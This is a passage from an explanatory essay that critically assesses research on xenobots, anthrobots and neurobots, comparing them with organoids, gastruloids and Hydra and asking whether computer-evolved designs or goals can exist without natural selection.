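The names of gene categories can be misleading. The "hearing" genes in xenobots include *GJB2*, which can cause deafness when faulty. But *GJB2* makes channels between neighbouring cells, and faults in it can also cause skin disease. Many genes associated with the liver are also active in xenobots, although xenobots have no liver.

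Pai and colleagues also looked for genes that become active in human tissue after death. These made up 3.5% of the 537 genes, or about 19, compared with 1.6% of normal skin genes. They suggest that the cells may carry some information that they are no longer part of a living organism. However, most of the 19 genes are involved in immunity, stress or insulin signalling, and cutting tissue out of an embryo could easily cause a stress response.

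### Do xenobots vary more than embryos?

Pai and colleagues also report that gene activity varies more between xenobots than between embryos. They think the cells may be trying different patterns of gene activity until they find one that suits their new body. They cite earlier experiments in which cells under unfamiliar stress changed the activity of many genes at random until some combination relieved the stress.

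The evidence that xenobots do this depends on estimating the variation between individuals from measurements of pools. The average of a large pool should vary less than the average of a small one, so the team multiplied the spread between pools by the square root of the number in each pool. That is about 7.1 for pools of 50 xenobots and 3.2 for pools of 10 embryos.

| | Xenobots | Embryos |
|---|---|---|
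| Average spread after the conversion, relative to the mean | 2.61 | 1.25 |
| The same figure with the multiplication undone | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Before the conversion, the xenobot pools varied slightly less than the embryo pools by this measure. The conversion is correct if pools differ only because they happen to contain different individuals. But they may also differ because of the parents, the handling or the sequencing, and a larger pool does not average out these differences. Multiplying them by 7.1 makes them look like large differences between individual xenobots.

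The converted figure is also suspiciously high. A transcript count cannot fall below zero, so a spread of 2.61 times the mean would require most xenobots to have very little of a typical transcript and a few to have a lot. Still, in the team's plot summarising all the genes, the xenobot pools were further apart than the embryo pools, so some of the extra variation may be real. Sequencing xenobots one at a time would test this most directly.

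Fotowat and colleagues used the same conversion and found that neurobots varied more than either plain xenobots or shams. Their neurobot pools contained 12 bots each, while pools of the other kinds contained five or six, so the conversion alone raises the neurobot figure by nearly half relative to the others. They also point out that the implants varied in size and contained cells from about 50 embryos.

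### Anthrobots before they swim

Of 22,518 transcripts, 8,992 (40%) differed in abundance between anthrobots and the cells they came from. But the anthrobots in this comparison had only just left the gel. Their cilia still faced inward, and they were not yet swimming. At this stage they are ordinary airway organoids, grown by an established method, so the 40% shows how much airway cells change when they form an organoid.

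Some of this change in gene activity probably happens whenever airway cells mature. *Human organoid technology for virus research* describes work by Clifton and colleagues, who could tell from which genes were active how far ordinary airway cells had developed. The anthrobot team grew flat airway tissue from the same cells as the anthrobots, but reports using it only in its estimate of epigenetic age. Measuring the flat tissue's gene activity too would show which changes are particular to anthrobots.

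The changes between day 0 and day 10 are more relevant, because this is when the balls turn inside out and begin to swim. Gumuskaya and colleagues also call these changes massive, but do not say how many genes are involved.

They also report that 13.4% of the genes that became more active by day 0 are active in the human morula, an embryo at the stage of a small solid ball of cells. This does not by itself show that the cells returned to an embryonic state, because the count included any gene above a fairly low level of activity in the morula, and many such genes do routine work in all kinds of cells. We need to know what share of all genes would pass the same test. If it were a third, for instance, 13.4% would be well below what a random list of genes would give.

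Some of the genes that became more active help to lay out an embryo. Two of them, *FOXA1* and *FOXA2*, also control how lung lining cells grow and mature, so their activity is unsurprising in balls of airway cells. Another, *SHH*, helps to distinguish left from right in an embryo and became active by day 10, but this does not mean that an anthrobot has a left and a right. Gumuskaya and colleagues say that researchers would need to map gene activity across the ball to find out whether it has such a hidden pattern.

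### Eye genes in neurobots

Fotowat and colleagues had better controls, because they compared neurobots with both plain xenobots and shams. Their results also show how easily gene activity shifts. Shams and plain xenobots both consist almost entirely of skin, yet 3,162 genes differed significantly in activity between them. Neurobots and plain xenobots differed in 10,352 genes, and many of those whose activity was most strongly raised in neurobots are involved in building neurons and the connections between them.

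More surprisingly, some of the genes active in neurobots are normally active in the eye. These include genes for rhodopsin and other light-sensitive pigments, and genes typical of several kinds of retinal cell. Fotowat and colleagues suggest that neurobots might respond to light, but they have not yet tested this or checked whether the cells make the corresponding proteins.

These genes may have little to do with the neurobot's new body. The vertebrate retina grows out of the embryonic brain, so young nerve cells might switch on eye genes as part of their normal development. Researchers could check by growing the same clumps of nerve precursors in a dish without the surrounding ball of skin. If the eye genes became active there too, the new body could not be the cause.

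A response to light would still be remarkable. Fotowat and colleagues cite earlier work in which tadpoles without normal eyes could sense light through eyes that researchers had grown on their tails. Frog nerves can therefore use eyes in unusual places, but those tadpoles had actual eyes, not just some of the genes for them.

### How old are the genes?

The studies of xenobots, anthrobots and neurobots all report a shift towards "ancient" genes. Researchers estimate a gene's age by comparing its protein with those of many other species and finding the most distant relatives with a similar protein. If a frog protein resembles one in bacteria, its gene probably existed before the ancestors of frogs and bacteria separated, so it goes into the oldest class, "all living organisms". If only other vertebrates have a similar protein, the gene probably dates from the first vertebrates. Pai and colleagues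 used 329 species and sorted frog genes into 16 age classes.

This method can underestimate a gene's age, because a protein that evolves quickly may stop resembling its distant relatives. It also gives the age of the gene, not of its present use. Every cell uses ancient genes to copy its DNA and obtain energy, so finding them active is not evidence that a cell has returned to an earlier way of life.

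For anthrobots, the team counted active genes in the two oldest classes.

| | All living organisms | Eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) |
|---|---|---|
| Source cells | 3,812 | 1,360 |
| Day 0 | 3,987 | 1,375 |
| Day 10 | 4,004 | 1,398 |

The number of active genes in the oldest class grew by 5%, nearly all of it before the balls could swim. The paper puts the largest increase at 209 genes, but its own counts give 192. Younger classes may have grown too, and if they also grew by 5%, there was no shift towards older genes.

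In neurobots, 54% of the genes that became more active belong to the two oldest age classes. Fotowat and colleagues point out that far fewer genes in these classes became less active. But across all classes, more genes increased in activity than decreased, so we would expect a difference in that direction for genes of any age. It would be better to compare the 54% with the share of all frog genes that belong to the two oldest classes. If that share were also about half, the 54% would not show that old genes were especially likely to become more active.

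Pai and colleagues compared the genes active in xenobots with those active in normal skin cells and found an excess of genes that date from early animals. They suggest that cells freed from the body can start up processes from their evolutionary past. One of their examples is a set of genes for making sugar from other substances. But they also think that xenobots may be short of yolk, and a shortage of food would be enough to explain why the cells use these genes. Modern animals still make sugar this way, so the cells would not have to revive an ancient process.

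### From changed genes to new abilities

Differences in gene activity show that cells are in a different state, but not that they can do something new. A cell may make a gene's RNA but little of the protein it encodes, or make the protein without the other parts that protein needs to work. The gene lists are more useful for suggesting experiments, such as the vibration test.

The lists also do not show what caused the change. Pai and colleagues conclude that the xenobot's new shape and behaviour altered its gene activity. But cutting out the cap could also have altered it, by injuring the tissue and removing signals from the rest of the embryo. To separate these causes, researchers could hold some caps flat so they cannot form a ball, and stop the cilia of others with a drug. If gene activity changed just as much in these caps, neither the shape nor the swimming would be responsible.

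For now, the answer depends on which level we look at.

| Level | What is old | What is or may be new |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | The genome | Possibly some combinations of active genes |
| Cells | Ciliated cells, mucus cells and neurons | No new cell type so far |
| Tissue | Sticking together, closing wounds and forming a ciliated surface | Keeping the tissue as a free ball, though biologists did this before xenobots |
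| Whole body | Small ciliated swimmers in other species | A swimmer made of frog skin or human airway cells |
| Effects on surroundings | Pushing fluid and particles with cilia | Gathering loose cells into new swimmers, and perhaps helping neurons cross a gap |

A biobot's ability would be new if the same cells lacked it as ordinary tissue and the mechanics of a ciliated ball did not explain it. The xenobots' response to vibration offers a good test. Researchers could take skin from tadpoles of the same age as mature xenobots, let it close into balls, and expose these balls and the xenobots to vibration. Both would be swimming balls of frog skin, but only the xenobots' cells would have matured in that form. If only the xenobots responded, researchers could then block the xenobots' gene for stereocilin, a protein found in the sensory hairs of the inner ear. If the response disappeared while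 the cilia kept beating normally, that would be strong evidence that skin cells were using a hearing gene in a body where it had never had that role.

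## How do organoids, gastruloids and cell clumps compare?

Biologists have been growing clumps of loose cells for more than a century, and many of these clumps organise themselves or recover from damage. If biobots do only what ordinary clumps can do, they aren't special evidence that goals can arise without selection. Some of the older cases are more impressive than biobots. Cells from a shredded *Hydra* rebuild the whole animal. Gastruloids are clumps of stem cells that lay out a body axis as an early embryo does, and they keep that axis in proportion when researchers change their size. But *Hydra* cells and gastruloids both build forms that evolution has already shaped. A biobot's form is new, but nobody has shown that its cells work to restore it.

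### Rebuilding an animal from loose cells

*Hydra* is a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, with a tube-shaped body made of two layers of cells. According to *DNA Repair Repertoire of the Enigmatic Hydra*, a piece 0.2 mm across can regrow the whole animal if it contains about 300 cells from the two layers. *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics* gives a figure of 150 to 300 cells, or about 1% of a normal adult.

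Clumps of separated *Hydra* cells can also reorganise themselves into a complete animal. *Anisotropic stretch biases the self-organization of actin fibers in multicellular Hydra aggregates* describes how researchers made such clumps. They cut the body columns out of 50 animals, soaked them for 20 minutes, and drew them in and out of a pipette until the tissue came apart. They then spun the cells into pellets and cut each pellet in two, so that each clump contained two or three animals' worth of cells.

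Sponges can do this too, as biologists have known for over 100 years, but they need the right cells. *Whole-Body Regeneration in Sponges* reports that fragments of one species usually die within 20 days without rebuilding a sponge if they come from an animal late in producing eggs or sperm. By then, many of the animal's most versatile cells have turned into other cell types.

This is a strong case of goal-directedness under the working definition, because the cells reach the same end state from very different starting points. Selection also explains it easily. A *Hydra* that regrows after an injury can still reproduce, and it regrows lost parts with the same mechanisms that maintain its body. Selection probably never favoured recovery from damage by a pipette specifically, but the general ability to regrow covers it, as with frog skin damaged by forceps. Unlike *Hydra* cells, the frog cells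 in a xenobot do not rebuild the animal they came from.

### Sorting by stickiness

In 1955, Townes and Holtfreter separated the cells of amphibian embryos and mixed cells from different tissues. The cells regrouped by tissue and rebuilt the embryo's layers, as *Cell adhesion and sorting in embryoid bodies* recounts.

The best-known explanation is the differential adhesion hypothesis, the idea that cells sort themselves because some kinds stick together more strongly than others. Suppose it takes 10 units of energy to separate two cells of a very sticky kind, 4 units to separate two of a less sticky kind, and 5 to separate one of each. Two mixed pairs are then held together by 10 units in total. If the cells swap partners to form one pair of each kind, the total rises to 14. Jostling cells tend to end up with their own kind because those groupings are harder to break up. The less sticky cells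 end up on the outside because cells at the surface have fewer neighbours, and less binding energy is lost when the missing bonds are weak. Oil and water separate for similar reasons.

Stickiness may not fully explain how cells sort. *Force-based three-dimensional model predicts mechanical drivers of cell sorting* notes that cells also sort when both kinds stick equally well. *Jamming transitions in cancer* reviews other theories that give a larger role to how strongly each cell's surface contracts. These explanations are all mechanical, and none requires a cell to detect where it belongs in the finished pattern.

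The same physics seems to start the rebuilding of a *Hydra*. *Hydroidfest 2016* describes time-lapse films by Olivier Cochet-Escartin in which the cells of the two layers separated within four hours, much as two liquids that don't mix would.

Sorting does not always finish. *Sculpting with stem cells* reports that clumps of 1,000 cells separate into two neat regions, but clumps of 10,000 form a patchwork. This is probably because nothing pulls a cell already surrounded by its own kind towards a larger patch further away, so the clump settles before it has fully separated. Sorting can therefore produce order from many starting points without correcting cases where it stops early.

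### Parts of organs

Organoids form more complicated structures. Gut stem cells grown in a gel form hollow balls with buds like the pits in the gut's lining. Embryonic stem cells can form an optic cup, the two-layered structure that becomes the retina. Airway organoids, the close relatives of anthrobots, also belong in this group.

In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues grew each brain organoid from 3,000 mouse embryonic stem cells. By day 10 the clump contained early forebrain cells, and by day 30 it had neurons typical of the upper and deep layers of the cortex. They steered the cells towards this result with drugs that block certain signals. According to *Morphogenetic Designs, and Disease Models in Central Nervous System Organoids*, the first brain organoids, from 2013, were less uniform and contained cells typical of several brain regions.

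Some organoids recover well from damage. Laboratories routinely multiply gut organoids by breaking them up and letting the pieces regrow. But the gut lining renews itself throughout life, so the organoids are using an ability that selection has favoured in animals.

### How a gastruloid finds its axis

To make a gastruloid, a researcher gathers about 300 mouse embryonic stem cells into a ball. Two days later, the researcher treats it for 24 hours with a drug that activates Wnt signalling, which helps form the rear of an embryo. By day five the ball has stretched into a rod, with different genes active at different points along its length. It resembles the rear of a mouse embryo but lacks the placenta and other supporting tissues that normally help guide development.

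The drug surrounds the ball evenly, so it can't determine which end becomes the rear. In *Early autonomous patterning of the anteroposterior axis in gastruloids*, Anlaş, Gritti and colleagues (2024) tracked *T*, a gene that marks the rear end. *T* was active throughout the ball at first, but by 48 hours, before they added the drug, it was more active on one side. Gastruloids that never received the drug developed the same asymmetry, though with weaker *T* activity. Cells with active *T* moved a lot and tended to flow towards the future rear, so cell sorting may help form the axis.

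Physicists have found simple rules that can produce parts of this process. In *Spontaneous elongation of 3D gastruloids from local cell polarity alignment* (2025), each simulated cell has a direction, lines up with its neighbours, and sticks to them more or less strongly depending on that direction. These rules are enough to make a ball of cells stretch into a rod. *Snap-Through Symmetry Breaking in Multicellular Aggregates* (2026) treats the gastruloid as a drop made of two materials. If the drop is elastic, it suddenly loses its symmetry when one material makes up a large enough share of it. Mechanics could therefore help determine when the axis forms, even if no cell tracks time.

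### Does the pattern keep its proportions?

*Research Advances in Gametogenesis and Embryogenesis Using Pluripotent Stem Cells* reports that a median of only 30% of the clumps in the first gastruloid experiments developed a front and a rear. With tighter control of the conditions, Thomas Gregor's group at the Institut Pasteur and Princeton got 97% to stretch along a single axis (Merle, Friedman and colleagues, 2024, *Precise and scalable self-organization in mammalian pseudo-embryos*). These rods could still have had their parts in the wrong places, so the group also measured where four proteins appeared along the gastruloid. The edge of the region containing the protein SOX2 varied between gastruloids by only 2.4% of their length. For all four proteins, the error was about the width of one or two cells.

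The team then changed the number of starting cells to produce gastruloids whose lengths differed by up to 2.3 times. For three of the four proteins, length explained 96–97% of the variation in where the edge fell. When the team rescaled all the gastruloids to the same length, the average patterns lined up, so the pattern stayed in proportion. The 96–97% figure alone wouldn't prove this, because an edge that was always 100 micrometres from the rear would also be farther from the front in a longer gastruloid, but such edges wouldn't line up after rescaling. With 100 to 500 starting cells, the remaining error was again one or two cell widths.

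Gastruloids control their proportions, as embryos do, but not their size. Merle and colleagues found that a gastruloid that starts with twice as many cells ends up with about twice as many. A mouse embryo of the wrong size adjusts its growth to compensate. They also found that gastruloids vary in overall shape.

In *Size-dependent temporal decoupling of morphogenesis and transcriptional programs in pseudoembryos*, Bennabi, Hansen and colleagues (2025) looked for size limits by starting pseudoembryos with 25 to 30,000 cells.

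| Starting cells | Shape | Gene activity on day 5, compared with a 300-cell start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Stretches early, then collapses by day 6 | Substantially different |
| 100 | One axis in over 95%, but many later collapse | About 30 genes differ |
| 300 | One axis in over 95% | Does not apply |
| 600 | Often several axes at first | About 30 genes differ |
| 1,800 | Several axes at first | Substantially different, with signs of low oxygen |

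Proportions also shifted in gastruloids that started with more than 600 cells, with the regions nearer the front taking up a larger share of the length on day five. *Morphogenetic constrains in the development of gastruloids* likewise found that shape and gene activity are robust within a range of sizes, and that the axis becomes less precise outside it.

The large gastruloids partly corrected themselves. Some had up to four front ends, judging by a gene that marks the front, but these moved closer together and merged. By day six, over 97% of gastruloids that started with 150 to 1,200 cells had only one front end. Their outlines improved much less, and most of the large ones still had no single clear axis. The merging resembles error correction, but the front ends merged once they were about 250 micrometres apart, whatever the size of the gastruloid, so they may simply join when they get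 close enough, like raindrops on a window.

### Cutting and joining gastruloids

Bennabi and colleagues also changed the size of gastruloids partway through development. On day three, when the gastruloids were still round, the team joined six that had started with 50 cells each. The combined gastruloids no longer collapsed. The team also cut 1,200-cell gastruloids into four, and most of the pieces formed a single axis. Joining four 300-cell gastruloids produced more with several axes. In the resized gastruloids, the position of the edge of the region with the protein FOXC1 matched their new size, not their starting size.

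This is better evidence of goal-directedness than anything biobots have done so far. The researchers changed the system in two opposite ways, and both times the cells produced a pattern that suited the altered body. They adjusted to a new length instead of returning to the old one, as a spring would.

However, the team cut and joined the gastruloids before they had an axis, so the experiment showed that gastruloids can reach the pattern from different starting points, but not that they can restore it after losing it. Cutting a finished gastruloid in half on day five would test this. If each half rebuilt the missing regions and shrank the others to fit, it would be regenerating as a piece of *Hydra* does.

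### Training neurons

Neurons in a dish can learn to meet a target, but the experimenters choose the target. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected human and mouse neurons to a simulated game of Pong. Electrical pulses indicated where the ball was, and the neurons' firing moved the paddle. The neurons received predictable stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss. They improved with this feedback, but not when they received only information about the ball.

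Many neuroscientists objected to the paper's language, and thirty signed a reply, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues' *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023). The NESS (2022), a sceptics' blog, argued that the neurons weren't playing Pong, because the same signals could be displayed in hundreds of other ways. An expert told the Science Media Centre that the results were interesting but "simple" circuit responses.

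Improvement at Pong may not require neurons. In *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory* (2024), Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi connected a lifeless gel to the game. Its accuracy rose by up to about 10%, according to Popular Science's *A lifeless hydrogel blob can play Pong*. Electric current moves charged particles in the gel, and their positions affect how the gel responds later. Strong told SciTechDaily that the team had shown memory but had yet to show learning.

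Robbins and colleagues had more demanding controls. They used 16 mouse brain organoids to balance a virtual pole on a cart. Pulses indicated the pole's angle, and the firing of selected neurons pushed the cart left or right. After the pole fell, software stimulated other neurons in the organoid if performance had dropped. In one condition it chose these neurons at random, and in another it favoured pairs whose stimulation had previously been followed by improvement. A 15-minute session counted as a success if the organoid did better than nearly all attempts by a simulated random controller.

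| Training | Successful sessions |
|---|---|
| None | 3 of 131 (2.3%) |
| Random | 3 of 68 (4.4%) |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 21 of 92 (22.8%) |
| Adaptive only | 64 of 141 (45.4%) |

The fairest comparison is between 22.8% and 4.4%, because those sessions came from experiments that alternated between conditions. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) instead compares 46% with 4.5%, which seems to set the adaptive-only experiments against random training from the alternating ones. The first comparison is still imperfect, because random training stimulated five neurons at a time and adaptive training stimulated two. Many sessions also came from the same organoids, so they are weaker evidence than 92 independent sessions would be.

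A trained organoid corrects disturbances by pushing the cart one way or the other as the pole tips. But the researchers chose the task and the neurons that controlled the cart, and switched to other neurons if the first ones did badly. The software kept the kinds of stimulation that worked, which makes the training resemble selection. After 45 minutes of rest, performance returned to its starting level. Keith Hengen, a biologist who was not involved, told UC Santa Cruz that the tissue has "no goals to pursue".

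### Where biobots fit

| Case | Does the end state match an evolved form? | Did researchers supply feedback? | Did they test recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hydra* and sponge cells | Yes, a whole animal | No | Yes, starting from separated cells |
| Mixed embryonic tissues | Partly, the normal layers | No | Yes, starting from mixtures, but large clumps stay patchy |
| Organoids | Mostly, part of an organ | No, though drugs often steer them | Yes for gut organoids, which regrow from pieces |
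| Gastruloids | Partly, the rear of an embryo | No, only a drug that reaches all sides | Yes, but only before the axis formed |
| Trained neurons | No, researchers chose the task | Yes | Yes, the organoids kept correcting a falling pole |
| Xenobots and anthrobots | No | No | Yes, but not whether an irregular body regains its own shape |

The hardest thing to explain would be a stable end state that matches no evolved form and that nobody trained the cells to reach. Xenobots and anthrobots come closest, but they return to a closed, rounded surface, which stretchy skin tends to form anyway. A gastruloid with four front ends is also unlike any normal mouse embryo, but it isn't stable, because the front ends merge.

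Researchers could look for a case that is harder to explain by combining tissues that never touch in an embryo. If cell sorting were all that happened, the tissues should settle into layers or patches. If they instead formed the same complicated arrangement every time, and rebuilt it after part of it was cut away, neither stickiness nor the history of the species would easily explain the result.

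## Can evolution in a computer stand in for natural selection?

A search inside a computer can explain why some xenobots have the shapes they do, but it doesn't give them a selection history like a frog's, because no living xenobot competed and none passes on its shape. How much the search explains about a real bot depends on how closely that bot behaves like the simulated one. For the walking xenobots of 2020, the team tested that similarity with a single design.

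### Breeding designs for distance

The 2020 search assembled its designs from cubes in a space 8 cubes long, 8 wide and 7 high. Each of the 448 positions could be empty, hold a passive cube that stood for skin, or hold a contractile cube that stood for heart muscle. That allows more than 10²¹³ arrangements. Kriegman (2020), in *Design for an Increasingly Protean Machine*, his doctoral thesis, gives the steps:

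1. The program makes 50 random designs.
2. It puts each design in a simulated environment, lets it settle for one second, and runs its muscle for ten. The score is the straight-line distance between the start and finish of the design's centre of mass, so a design that returns to its starting point scores nothing.
3. It makes a randomly altered copy of every design and adds one new random design, which brings the total to 101.
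4. It cuts the population back to 50, favouring designs that travelled far, and returns to step 2.

A small network of formulas describes each design. The network takes a position and returns what belongs there, so one mutation can reshape a whole side of the body. The program also favours designs from younger lineages, because a new random design would otherwise lose to designs that have had hundreds of generations to improve. It favours designs with less muscle as well.

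The team ran the search 100 times, for 1,000 generations each, or about 5 million designs in total. In Scientific American's *These Researchers Used AI to Design a Completely New ‘Animal Robot’*, Bongard speaks of AI producing "billions and billions" of candidates, but this search was much smaller.

### Making the simulation more like the dish

The first designs that the evolutionary search favored were useless as blueprints for real xenobots. The team had simulated dry land and let the search tune the timing of every muscle cube. The best designs consisted entirely of muscle and bounded along, with no part of the body touching the ground for 47% of the gait on average. Real muscle-driven xenobots can't move this way because they never leave the bottom of the dish.

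Kriegman and colleagues changed the simulation and ran the search again. They imitated water by weakening gravity and adding drag. They also gave the muscle cubes random timings that mutations could not alter, so a lineage could improve only through its shape and the placement of its muscle. The new winning designs touched the ground 93.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% before.

The simulated muscle cubes swelled as well as contracted, whereas heart muscle only contracts. They also beat with random timing, which favoured shapes that turned uncoordinated beating into steady travel. The muscle cells in the real bots beat in step, so the search had selected the shape partly for solving a problem that the living bots didn't have.

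Before building anything, the team took the best design from each run and simulated 20 versions of it with altered muscle timings. They ranked the designs by how well they kept moving, then checked them in that order. To pass, a design needed a complete layer of a single tissue at the top and bottom, no gaps narrow enough to heal shut, and at least as much skin as muscle.

The first design to pass all three tests was 15th on the list. Twelve of the 14 designs above it had too much muscle, and for three of them this was the only failure. The team could presumably have built those three, but rejected them because muscle uses a lot of energy and leaves less room for other kinds of cell that later bots might need. The team therefore chose which shape to build partly on the basis of its plans for future xenobots, and not only on how far the designs travelled.

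Better simulations would narrow the gap, but *Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots* (2024) notes that it is generally hard to guarantee that simulated behaviour will carry over to reality. Its method produces many different designs to raise the chance that one will work. Le and colleagues avoid simulated bodies by learning from films of real xenobots, but films cover only the stimuli that someone has already tried, and theirs support control of just three behaviours.

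### Upright and upside down

The team built six xenobots to the chosen design. They suppressed cilia with injected RNA because, in early trials, every bot with cilia moved, in unpredictable directions, so even a bad design would have looked like a success.

To compare the 27 upright runs with the simulation's prediction, Kriegman divided the directions into forward, backward, left and right. All six bots went forward, as predicted, but one hardly moved, so he cautiously counted it as a failure. If each bot had picked one of the four directions at random, at least five of the six would have matched the prediction about 0.5% of the time.

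This is good evidence that the bots shared a direction, but weaker evidence that the simulation can predict directions in general. All six had the same design. If bots of one design tend to go the same way for any reason, a random prediction would still be right one time in four. Testing several designs with different predicted headings would be a much harder test.

In 22 more runs with the bots upside down, they travelled much shorter distances (P < 0.0001), as they did in simulation (P < 0.001). Only one of the six bots moved forward appreciably on its back, probably because its heart tissue lay closer to its back than the others' did.

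The P value for the dish is too small because it was calculated by counting repeated runs of one bot as separate observations, which Kriegman had declined to do when testing direction. With one result per bot, six bots could not give a P value below about 0.03 in a standard two-sided version of this test. The effect is still easy to believe, since five of the six bots barely advanced.

The bots were also only rough copies of the design. When Kriegman compared images of a built xenobot with the model, the worst mismatch averaged 38% of the body's largest diameter. This measure records only the worst point, so most of the body matched better. But the bot in this comparison was assembled from separated cells, while for the movement tests the team stacked whole pieces of tissue, which is faster but places the muscle less accurately.

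To test whether the winning shape walks better than the shapes the search discarded, researchers could build ten high-scoring designs and ten low-scoring ones with the same amount of muscle, and see which travel farther. Turning a bot over doesn't test this. Bongard told Scientific American that each bot takes about four hours to make, so building all 20 would take around 80 hours at the microscope.

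### A score for replication

The 2021 search looked for bodies that would keep replicating. Kriegman and colleagues started each run with 16 random shapes and simulated a dish containing nine copies of one shape among 1,262 loose cells. After three simulated seconds, the program removed the parents and any piles that were too small. Larger piles became the next generation, and the program topped up the loose cells and started again. When no pile was large enough, it gave the shape a score:

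f = s/p + g

Here g is the number of generations of offspring, s is the number of cubes in the largest pile at the end, and p is the number of cubes a pile needs to become a new bot, which the team set at 108. One run in the paper began with a sphere and led to a ring and then a C. The pile sizes below are approximate for the first two shapes, and I made up the size of the last pile for the C.

| Shape | Generations (g) | Largest final pile (s) | Score (f) |
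|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0 | 80 | 80/108 + 0 = 0.74 |
| Ring | 1 | 55 | 55/108 + 1 = 1.51 |
| C | 2 | 27 | 27/108 + 2 = 2.25 |

The fraction is most useful early on. Without it, every shape that produced no offspring would score zero, and the program couldn't favour the ones that came close.

The scores can be used to rank shapes, but not to predict how many generations a real bot will produce. A simulated pile had to be at least two-thirds the size of a normal sphere to count as offspring, while in the dish a pile with a sixtieth of an adult's cells could swim. The team set the simulated threshold high so that few random shapes would meet it, and to compensate for other inaccuracies in the simulation.

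After scoring the shapes, the program made a mutated copy of each and added a new random one. It then compared shapes in pairs, deleting a shape if it was both older and worse than the other, until 16 remained. Across 49 runs, the search often produced a C shape with one narrow opening. In the dish, C-shaped parents led to more generations than spheres did, though in only eight trials. Unlike the walking experiment, this one compared a shape that the search had kept with one that no search had selected.

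Since spheres replicate too, simulated selection explains the mouth of the C but not replication itself.

In another version, the team left the spheres unchanged and searched for arrangements of walls in the dish. The best arrangements also increased the number of generations in simulation. Spheres in a real dish built this way might replicate for longer, but only the walls would have been through selection.

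### Whose history is it?

In Funk's *Self-healing “Xenobots” mean a future with living machines*, Levin says that the 2020 xenobots "had an evolutionary history, it just wasn't on Earth". There is a good case for this. The search kept designs with muscle in certain places because they travelled farther, which partly explains why a walker's muscle is where it is. The researchers could not have given that explanation in advance, because they had asked for distance without knowing which shape would provide it.

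The record of this selection is also unusually complete. Biologists have to infer what hearts were selected for in the past, but the criterion used to score the walkers is written in the code.

However, the program selected designs by calculating how far they would travel, without any real body moving. This matters little if a real body of the same shape would travel in the same way, but the bounding designs show that it may not. A frog-tissue copy of one of these designs would have a shape selected for simulated bounding, but could never bound itself. Simulated selection can explain what a living bot does only where the simulation predicts that behaviour correctly.

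Inheritance is a bigger problem. Kriegman notes in his thesis that evolution happens only in the computer and development only in the dish. If a walker did unusually well because of a quirk in its tissue, it would have no offspring to inherit the quirk, and the program would not copy it. The C-shaped xenobots do have offspring, but these are round. The team used what they learned from real bots to change the simulation, but this altered the test for later designs and did not give any successful bot descendants.

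Another objection is that any purpose here belongs to the designers. Kriegman told Scientific American that people supply the goal and the computer searches for a body that meets it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly says that a conventional machine gets its criteria for success from outside, even if it learns. It suggests that a biobot would differ if its own living material partly produced or reorganised how it senses and acts. The simulated walkers had no senses and did not do this.

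A standard set by people doesn't rule out a selection history. Breeders wanted fast greyhounds, and greyhounds are fast because the faster dogs had more puppies, which inherited their speed. Biologists do something similar with microbes. *Artificial selection methods from evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution* describes how they score living variants for a useful trait and pick the best, much as an evolutionary algorithm does with designs. In both cases selection acts on the living things themselves, but it never acted on xenobots.

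The designers' purpose can also differ from what the search selects. In one 2020 search, the team wanted bodies that would carry an object, and scored them by how far the object moved. They tried to rule out dragging by ending the trial if the object pressed into the floor, but in the simulated water a light object could touch the floor without pressing into it. Most of the resulting designs survived because they pushed or dragged the object. The team then required the body to enclose the object completely.

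### Dogs, wipers and balls of skin

| Trait | What competed? | Who or what set the standard? | How does the trait get copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frog's heart | Living animals | Survival and reproduction | Offspring inherit it |
| A greyhound's speed | Living dogs | Breeders | Offspring inherit it |
| A windscreen wiper's shape | Perhaps prototypes | The manufacturer | A factory repeats the design |
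| A walking xenobot's shape | Simulated bodies | Researchers | A person carves it |
| A C-shaped xenobot's mouth | Simulated bodies | Researchers | A person carves it |
| A basal xenobot's roundness | Nothing | Nobody | Each piece of skin closes into a ball |

The carved xenobots are most like a wiper whose manufacturer tested thousands of versions on a computer. This comparison needs care, because *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* argues that biological fitness has no counterpart among artefacts, and that we should look instead at how people reproduce and use them. By that standard, the C shape has little history so far. If laboratories kept making C-shaped bots because earlier ones had replicated well, the success of real bots would help explain why there were more of them.

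Philosophers have also considered designed organisms. *Organism and Artifact?* discusses how to understand functions in living systems that come from intelligent design rather than natural selection. A carved xenobot only partly fits this description, because only its shape came from a design process.

How a shape came about doesn't affect how it moves. Kriegman's group has since developed a method that doesn't rely on random mutations. Xenobot Lab's *Endoskeletal robots* describes it as tracing a robot's failures back to particular parts of its body. If that method produced the walker's exact shape, a frog-tissue copy would crawl just as well. Only the explanation of its shape would change, because there would have been no competing variants.

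Simulated selection can't be the general source of what xenobots do, because it doesn't explain why basal xenobots swim, heal and gather loose cells. Kriegman told Scientific American that bots with cilia also move much faster than the muscle-driven ones.

Neither search selected for pursuing a goal. The walkers' score rewarded distance, and the replicators' score rewarded the piles they made and the number of generations they produced. The simulated bodies had no senses, so they couldn't detect that they had gone off course. Keeping walkers that travel well despite badly timed muscles selects for sturdy shapes, not for the ability to correct mistakes.

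The program could instead score how well bodies correct their course, by starting each one in several places, knocking it sideways, and counting how often it still reached a target. The simulated bodies would need senses, and a living copy would need cells that sense the same thing and can change how the bot moves. Kriegman described adding sensors as the obvious next step, so that xenobots could move towards or away from a stimulus.

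## Can something have a goal or function without a selection history?

Philosophers disagree about whether functions require a history of selection. Under the stricter historical theories, the cilia of a basal xenobot are for moving fluid, not for swimming. Under theories that define function by what a part does now, the cilia may be for swimming too. Most theories of goals don't require a selection history, so a xenobot could have a goal even if its swimming had no function. A biobot that clearly steered towards something could be a serious problem for the historical theories, but nobody has found one yet.

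A function is what a part or trait is for, while a goal is the end state a system directs its behaviour towards. A zebra's stripes may have the function of deterring flies, but the stripes have no goal. A dog chasing a car has the goal of catching it, although no part or trait of the dog has the function of catching cars. We can therefore ask what a xenobot's cilia are for and, separately, whether the xenobot is trying to get anywhere.

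### Functions from selection

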